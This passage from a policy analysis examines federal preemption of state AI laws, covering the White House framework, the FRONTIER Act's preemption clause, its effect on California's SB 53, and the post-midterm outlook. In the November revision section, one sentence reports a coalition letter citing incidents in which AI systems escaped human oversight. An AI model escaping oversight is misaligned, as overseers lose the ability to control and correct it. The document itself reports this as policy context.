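None of these studies compares a company's cost of complying with several state laws to its cost of complying with one national law of similar strictness. That comparison is needed to test the argument for preemption, which is that differences between state laws add costs beyond those of being regulated. The App Association itself concedes, in a statement quoted by S&P Global, that "the full economic impact remains uncertain". The claim that the patchwork imposes ruinous costs on start-ups is therefore unproven, though it could be true of some firms, especially small ones that sell chatbots in many states.

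### How far the laws really conflict

*Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) examined 276 AI laws that states enacted between 2023 and 2025 and found that only 33, in 12 states, contained rules specifically for developers or deployers. Most of the rest dealt with deepfakes, state budgets, government use of AI and similar subjects. Hayden wrote the memo for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that wants strong protections for children online. He accepts that a narrowly drafted federal law could usefully preempt some state rules, but he rejects Sacks's picture of states going in fifty directions. The count of 33 may be low, since Hayden also lists 69 consumer protection laws, many of which must affect businesses in some way, but even so no company faces anything close to fifty regimes.

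State rules for frontier models differ, but no state requires what another forbids. CSIS found that state bills agree on the main duties, which are to write and publish a safety framework and to assess and reduce each model's risks. They differ on details such as audits and deadlines. A developer can satisfy both New York and California by meeting whichever state's reporting deadline is shorter, though it must fill out two sets of forms. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report on the three states' laws, the American Enterprise Institute, which is usually skeptical of regulation, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point."

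Chatbot laws are messier, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) describes an "increasingly fragmented compliance landscape". According to Engine, Georgia's law covers chatbots embedded in other products, which earlier proposals did not cover. A tutoring app might therefore count as a regulated chatbot in one state but not in another. Strict age checks also conflict with privacy because companies have to collect more information about their users to perform them.

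The best example for Sacks's side comes from Tennessee, a Republican state. According to Engine, SB 1493 now makes it a serious felony there to knowingly train an AI system to simulate human conversation or provide emotional support, and lets courts order a company to shut down or retrain an offending model. Training a different model for users in Tennessee is much harder than showing them a different warning label. If prosecutors read the law as broadly as Engine does, one state could in effect forbid a product that the other 49 allow, and a federal law would be a reasonable response.

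### Whether companies follow the strictest state

Crenshaw and Richards say that businesses operating nationally are "effectively bound by the most restrictive state laws". *The high price of regulating AI*, a Washington Examiner commentary, describes the alternative as dividing the country into separate markets with separate releases.

The argument that the strictest state ends up setting the rules for the whole country conflicts with the complaint about fifty regimes. If every company follows that state's rules everywhere, each has only one set to follow, though the rules may be bad and people in other states did not vote for them. If a company instead tailors its product to each state, it pays to comply with different rules, but California's rules then don't determine what it sells in Ohio. Both problems can exist for different products, but the same rule can't cause both.

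Companies seem to be settling on one standard for frontier safety. OpenAI described its support for the Illinois bill as a kind of "reverse federalism", in which a few large states set a standard that the rest of the market follows. A company needs only one safety framework per model, and people in other states can read the one it publishes for California. OpenAI's endorsement suggests that it accepts this arrangement, at least while the large states copy one another's rules.

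Companies can often treat states differently when they sell consumer products, as xAI said it would in Minnesota. Whether they do depends mostly on which part of the product the law covers. A rule on training affects everyone, but a company can limit a required warning, age check or change to a single feature to users in one state, though this takes some engineering work and some guessing about where users live.

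### What polls can tell Congress

Business groups often cite a Chamber of Commerce survey in which 65% of small business owners worried about the costs of complying with different state laws, up 14 percentage points from 2024. CIO Dive reported that the question covered state laws on privacy, AI and technology together. A third of owners also said they would use less AI if they had to comply with rules like Colorado's and California's. The Chamber, which campaigns for preemption, conducted the survey itself. The answers show that owners are worried, but not what they want Congress to do, since an owner who dislikes differing state laws may also dislike having none.

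The Institute for Family Studies asked about preemption more directly in a 2025 survey by the polling firm YouGov. Voters opposed the ten-year moratorium then before Congress by about three to one. The institute was campaigning against the moratorium, so it also had a stake in the result. Most respondents had probably given the subject little thought before the survey.

The moratorium is also the easiest form of preemption to oppose, because it offered voters nothing in exchange for the state laws it suspended. The result is little evidence of how voters would judge a federal law that replaced SB 53 with equally strict duties, or one with weaker duties.

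## Congress's own preemption bills, from the March 2026 framework to the FRONTIER Act

Even if the GUARDRAILS Act passed, Congress could still override the same state laws later. The bill would cancel a president's instructions to federal agencies, but a valid federal statute displaces conflicting state law without them. A preemption statute would not cancel the December 2025 order. If it displaced only state laws on frontier models, for example, the Justice Department could keep fighting Colorado over its law on automated decisions.

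States would have far fewer defenses against a preemption statute than they have against the order, because Congress may regulate AI development as interstate commerce. The main limit comes from *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorize sports betting. The Court held that Congress cannot tell legislatures which laws to pass, and that a valid preemption clause has to regulate private parties or give them rights. Opponents of the 2025 moratorium might have used *Murphy* to challenge it, since it offered no federal rules to replace the state ones. The main House proposals of 2026 are less vulnerable to that challenge because they would impose federal duties on developers.

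### The White House framework of March 2026

On March 20, 2026, the White House published its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, the recommendation to Congress that section 8 of the order had called for. Michael Kratsios and David Sacks prepared it, and Sacks's 130-day term as special adviser expired days after its release. The four-page document has 27 recommendations (Digital Health Insights, *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress*, 2026). It is not binding (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But it went further than the administration's earlier AI plans by explicitly asking Congress to legislate, according to *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

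Morrison Foerster's *Trump Administration Releases National AI Policy Framework* lists preemption as one of the framework's seven subjects, alongside child protection, infrastructure, intellectual property, free speech, innovation and workforce training. Under the framework, Congress would override state laws that "impose undue burdens" or undermine the national strategy for AI dominance, according to Reed Smith's *Decoding the 2026 White House AI blueprint*. "Undue" is about as vague a standard for legislators as "onerous" is for the Commerce Department.

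Under the framework, states would keep authority over child safety, fraud prevention, zoning and government procurement, according to *Trump Admin Releases National AI Framework on March 20, 2026*, an entry in an online tracker. That list is close to the exemptions in section 8(b) of the order, but adds fraud prevention. SB 53 and the RAISE Act fit none of the four categories. The framework would also have Congress leave AI oversight to the agencies that already supervise each industry and create no new regulator. If Congress had followed it closely, it might have displaced the states' frontier laws without giving anyone the job of replacing them.

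Democrats disliked the framework from the start, and Republicans had more than one plan. Two days before the framework came out, Senator Marsha Blackburn, whose withdrawal from a deal with Ted Cruz had helped defeat the moratorium, released a discussion draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. According to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, the bill would give developers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm to users and require regular risk assessments. The law firm Alston & Bird found that the draft generally followed the framework's priorities but differed on copyright, developers' liability and the repeal of Section 230, which shields websites from lawsuits over what their users post.

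### The June draft

The first detailed bipartisan proposal came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on research and technology, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. On June 4, they and two more members of each party released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Trahan had already faced significant pushback over its three-year preemption of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

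By then the debate had grown to include federal safety rules as well as limits on the states. In *Congress Should Do Something*, LawAI analyst Bullock (2026) traces the change to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, whose abilities in cyberattack and defense alarmed officials. The administration had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI. Federal safety rules now had some support in both parties, and the question was how much state authority Congress would take in exchange.

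The draft's safety rules resemble those in California's SB 53. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. They would also have to hire an independent verification organization, an outside auditor licensed by the Commerce Department. California does not require this. The auditor would check whether the framework was good enough and whether the developer followed it. Much of the rest of the draft covers job losses, cybersecurity and research funding.

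In return, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. They could still regulate "activities occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model. The draft also preserved laws of general application and common law remedies, such as negligence suits. The preemption clause would expire after three years, but the summary gives no expiry date for the developers' duties, so states would probably then be able to add their own development rules to the federal ones.

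House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quoted Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, as saying the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety anyone had proposed, but that its preemption clause was broad enough to make it harmful overall.

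The clause is broad because many rules about an AI product involve its development. A state that required chatbot makers to train their models not to encourage self-harm would be regulating development, even if its goal was to protect children from what the chatbot said after release. The summary mentions no exemption for child safety, so the state would have to rewrite its rule as a requirement for the finished product.

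### How H.R. 9925 grew out of the draft

On July 23 the same six members introduced H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill is a rewritten part of the June draft. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, calls it the draft's "frontier-oversight core". The sponsors left out the draft's sections on workers, cybersecurity and research, and its protection for whistleblowers.

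The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) made the draft's remaining rules stricter. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days in the draft. Large developers would need an outside audit every year to check that they followed their own frameworks. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a licensed organization to judge, at least every six months, whether their protections were adequate. The commerce secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

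The new preemption clause is narrower than the old one but has no expiry date. Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" on three subjects:

- disclosure of how a developer assesses and manages catastrophic risks
- audits and other outside checks related to those risks
- reports to government about safety incidents

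Under Section 9(c), states could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors, and set rules for government purchases. Colorado's duties for employers that use AI to make decisions would survive, as would most state chatbot laws, at least where they protect children.

Public Knowledge had opposed the broader preemption but backed the bill once its sponsors narrowed the clause to catastrophic risk, according to a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on auditing AI companies, also welcomed the "narrower preemption" in a statement archived by Capitol Releases.

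### What section 9(b) would displace

The word "new" is the hardest part of the clause to interpret. Suppose California sues a developer for failing to publish a safety framework, and the developer argues that section 9(b) blocks the case. "New" could mean that the obligation dates from after the federal act, in which case California could enforce SB 53, which became law in 2025. It could also mean that the obligation goes beyond federal law, in which case California could enforce only the parts of SB 53 that match the federal rules. Or the word may add nothing, in which case California could not enforce its requirement at all.

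The sponsors evidently intended the broadest of these. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The phrase "adopt or enforce" also suggests this, since there would be little reason to ban enforcement if existing laws were unaffected. But a judge starts with the text Congress passes and may give a sponsor's summary little weight. Deleting the word "new" would remove most of the doubt.

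Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group whose president criticized the White House over the Utah bill, objected that preemption would begin immediately, while the market for licensed auditors would take years to develop. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, states would lose their authority over the three subjects that day, and the Commerce Department would have until late August to set up a channel for incident reports. Large developers would not have to publish federal safety frameworks or undergo audits until March 2028. The semiannual assessments would start even later, a year after the department had licensed the first organization able to do them.

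Most of these companies already publish frameworks for California, and they might well leave them online during the gap. But no state could make the companies follow their frameworks, and the federal duty to do so would not yet apply. The sponsors could easily close the gap by keeping each part of SB 53 in force until its federal replacement took effect.

ARI also warned that the clause might preempt laws that protect patients and consumers from ordinary AI failures. The problem comes from the bill's definitions. Those for disclosure and audits refer to catastrophic risk, but the one for incident reports covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and the bill defines a developer as almost anyone who builds or owns a model. If a state required makers of diagnostic software to report errors that injured patients, a company could argue that section 9(b) displaced the rule.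 The rule would be safe if it covered all medical devices, because it would then be a general law.

The clause covers disclosure, outside checks and reports, which make up most of what the current state frontier laws require. It does not expressly cover stricter state laws that forbid the release of an unreasonably dangerous model, as the original RAISE Act did, or that require developers to be able to shut a model down. Courts would have to decide whether those laws are preempted. Companies would probably argue that they obstruct the federal scheme, and section 9(c) suggests that its drafters did not expect states to regulate the release of models.

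### What would be left of SB 53

The effect on California's law depends heavily on the choice of preemption clause. For H.R. 9925, the table follows the sponsors' broad reading of section 9(b). The last column assumes a floor that keeps H.R. 9925's federal duties and displaces only weaker state rules. The answers are inferences from the bill texts and summaries, since no court has considered any of them.

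| What SB 53 requires | June draft | H.R. 9925 | Federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Probably blocked for three years; similar federal duty | Blocked; similar federal duty after a year | Stricter parts survive |
| Publish risk assessments with each new model | May survive, because the duty arises at deployment | Blocked; similar federal duty at once | Stricter parts survive |
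| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Unclear | Blocked; summaries go to the Commerce Department | Probably survives if the state wants its own copy |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | May survive for deployed models; federal deadline also 15 days | Blocked; federal deadline of 72 hours | Blocked as weaker |
| Protect whistleblowers | Probably survives; draft adds federal protection | Survives | Survives |

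The effect of the June draft is the least certain because a single duty can apply both before and after deployment. If thieves stole an unreleased model, a company could argue that California's reporting rule was regulating development. If the model were already on sale, the rule would be permitted. The treatment of internal use is even less clear, because H.R. 9925 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, which would exclude a developer's own use, but the summary of the June draft refers to "internal and external deployment".

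Californians would lose very little on paper under H.R. 9925, because the federal duties match or exceed most of those in SB 53. A developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, even if nobody was hurt, while SB 53 requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. State attorneys general could opt in to receive federal reports and could sue under the federal act for up to $1 million per violation per day. A state's case would have to pause if the US attorney general sued over the same violations.

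Some companies would no longer have to publish a framework, however. SB 53's strictest duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. H.R. 9925 requires a framework only from those that spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue. California now requires a framework from a frontier developer with $600 million in annual revenue that spent $800 million on AI over three years. H.R. 9925 would not, and section 9(b) would stop California from requiring one. The bill would cover a start-up that spends billions before it earns much, which SB 53 largely does not.

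The larger loss would come later, if the audits proved too weak or the Commerce Department neglected them. California could not then add its own disclosure or audit requirement, and Illinois could not keep its experiment with mandatory audits. Those states would have to persuade Congress to amend the act, whereas the June draft would have restored their authority after three years.

### The November revision

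Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Meanwhile, pressure on Congress was shifting away from preemption. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies asked for binding federal safety standards that left states free to go further. They wrote that Congress should not "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards", and cited incidents over the summer in which AI systems had escaped human oversight. Public Knowledge also signed, although it had backed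 H.R. 9925.

On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, reports that the new version does not preempt stronger state laws. It calls the absence of such preemption from this bill and two others "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The revision therefore provides the floor that the coalition wanted, but Obernolte, the Republican who made the original bipartisan, is not formally a sponsor. Trahan has said that she and Obernolte are still talking.

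### Who decides which law is stronger

A federal floor works only if someone can tell whether a state law is stronger or weaker than it. The comparison is easy for incident reports in California, because H.R. 9925 has a shorter deadline than SB 53 and defines an incident more broadly.

Fines are harder to compare because which law allows the larger one depends on how long a violation lasts. New York can fine a developer up to $3 million for a repeat violation of the RAISE Act, while H.R. 9925 allows up to $1 million per violation per day. If a company publishes a required report one day late for the second time, New York's maximum fine is three times the federal one. If the report is ten days late, the federal fine could reach $10 million.

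Unless Congress chose someone else, judges would decide whether a state law was preempted. A developer could raise preemption as a defense when a state sued it, or sue first, as xAI did in Colorado. Judges in different states might disagree, and a final answer could take years. Comparing the laws one requirement at a time would be easier than ranking whole statutes, but companies might then have to follow a federal deadline and a state definition, and face whichever fine was higher.

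Congress could instead give the decision to an agency. The Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010 lets states protect consumers more than federal law does and lets the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau determine whether a state law is inconsistent with the act. The obvious agency for AI is the Commerce Department, which would run the auditing system under H.R. 9925. But Trump has ordered that department to list onerous state AI laws, and a secretary who shared Trump's view could decide that a state law he disliked was different from federal law rather than stronger.

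Sponsors could avoid most of these disputes with a plain clause that lets states add any requirement a company can meet while obeying federal law, since nobody would then need to rank the laws. But companies would still have several sets of rules to follow, so the clause would do little for those who want a single national standard.

A clause like that could protect states better than the GUARDRAILS Act would. Congress may authorize states to regulate interstate commerce in ways the Constitution would otherwise forbid, as long as it does so unmistakably. If it expressly approved stronger state laws on frontier AI, companies would lose their dormant Commerce Clause argument against those laws. Repealing the order would leave that argument intact. Neither step would affect a claim based on free speech or equal protection, since Congress cannot authorize a state to violate either.

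### The other bills in Congress

Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, like Trahan's revision, would not preempt stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft that would put government evaluators inside AI companies, let the commerce secretary block a dangerous release, and hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Beyer and Sara Jacobs, who also lead the GUARDRAILS Act, wrote the draft with Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah. Jacobs's office published *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) on the same day that Trahan's revision appeared.

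Beyer and Jacobs have found a Republican partner for the SAFE AI Act, which would set up a whole system of federal regulation, but not for their one-sentence repeal of Trump's order. This is perhaps because a Republican can support the SAFE AI Act without voting against Trump by name.

Among the preemption bills, the July version of H.R. 9925 remains pending until the session ends on January 3, 2027. Blackburn's proposal shows that some Republicans want federal duties along with national uniformity. Supporters could also try to add preemption to the annual defense bill, as they did in 2025. Doris Matsui, later a lead sponsor of the GUARDRAILS Act, helped organize the opposition to that attempt, and her office published a letter against it to the leaders of both chambers (Office of Rep. Doris Matsui, 2025). A second attempt would be difficult now that even the original Democratic sponsor of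 the FRONTIER Act supports a federal floor that states can exceed.

### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. They will take over the House in January, according to News From The States' *New US House Democrats reinforce push for congressional stock-trading ban* (2026), and the Senate as well. Brett Guthrie and Ted Cruz, who both favor preemption, will lose control of the committees where the two versions of the GUARDRAILS Act have sat since March.

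That makes a hearing and a House vote on repeal much more likely. Democrats could pass the bill in the House without Republican votes, but its 36 supporters in June were far from a majority, and party leaders would have to give it floor time. The Senate filibuster and a likely veto would still stand in the way. For the next two years, a House vote might mainly put members on record.

The election does more damage to the chances of preemption. Republicans will no longer be able to use budget reconciliation, which let them attempt the 2025 moratorium without Democratic votes. Any bill that overrides state AI laws will then have to satisfy Democratic leaders in both chambers, and most Democrats have opposed giving up state authority even in exchange for federal rules.

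Democrats cannot easily enact a floor either, because they need Trump's signature. He has asked for a single national standard since 2025, and technology companies that accept federal audits will want protection from further state rules in return. But the two sides have some room for a deal. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalize the administration's current approach to new models, and the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Congress might agree on one federal form and deadline for incident reports and leave states free to regulate everything else. That would remove some duplicated work without a fight over Colorado or children's chatbots.

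The GUARDRAILS Act could become part of such a bargain. Its operative sentence would fit into any federal AI bill, and Trump might give up the order more readily if he could say that Congress had passed the national framework he asked for. None of its sponsors appears to have announced a plan to reintroduce it in January. Beyer and Jacobs could reintroduce it separately or add the sentence to the SAFE AI Act. Adding it there would give it a better chance of passing Congress, but they might lose Maloy's support.
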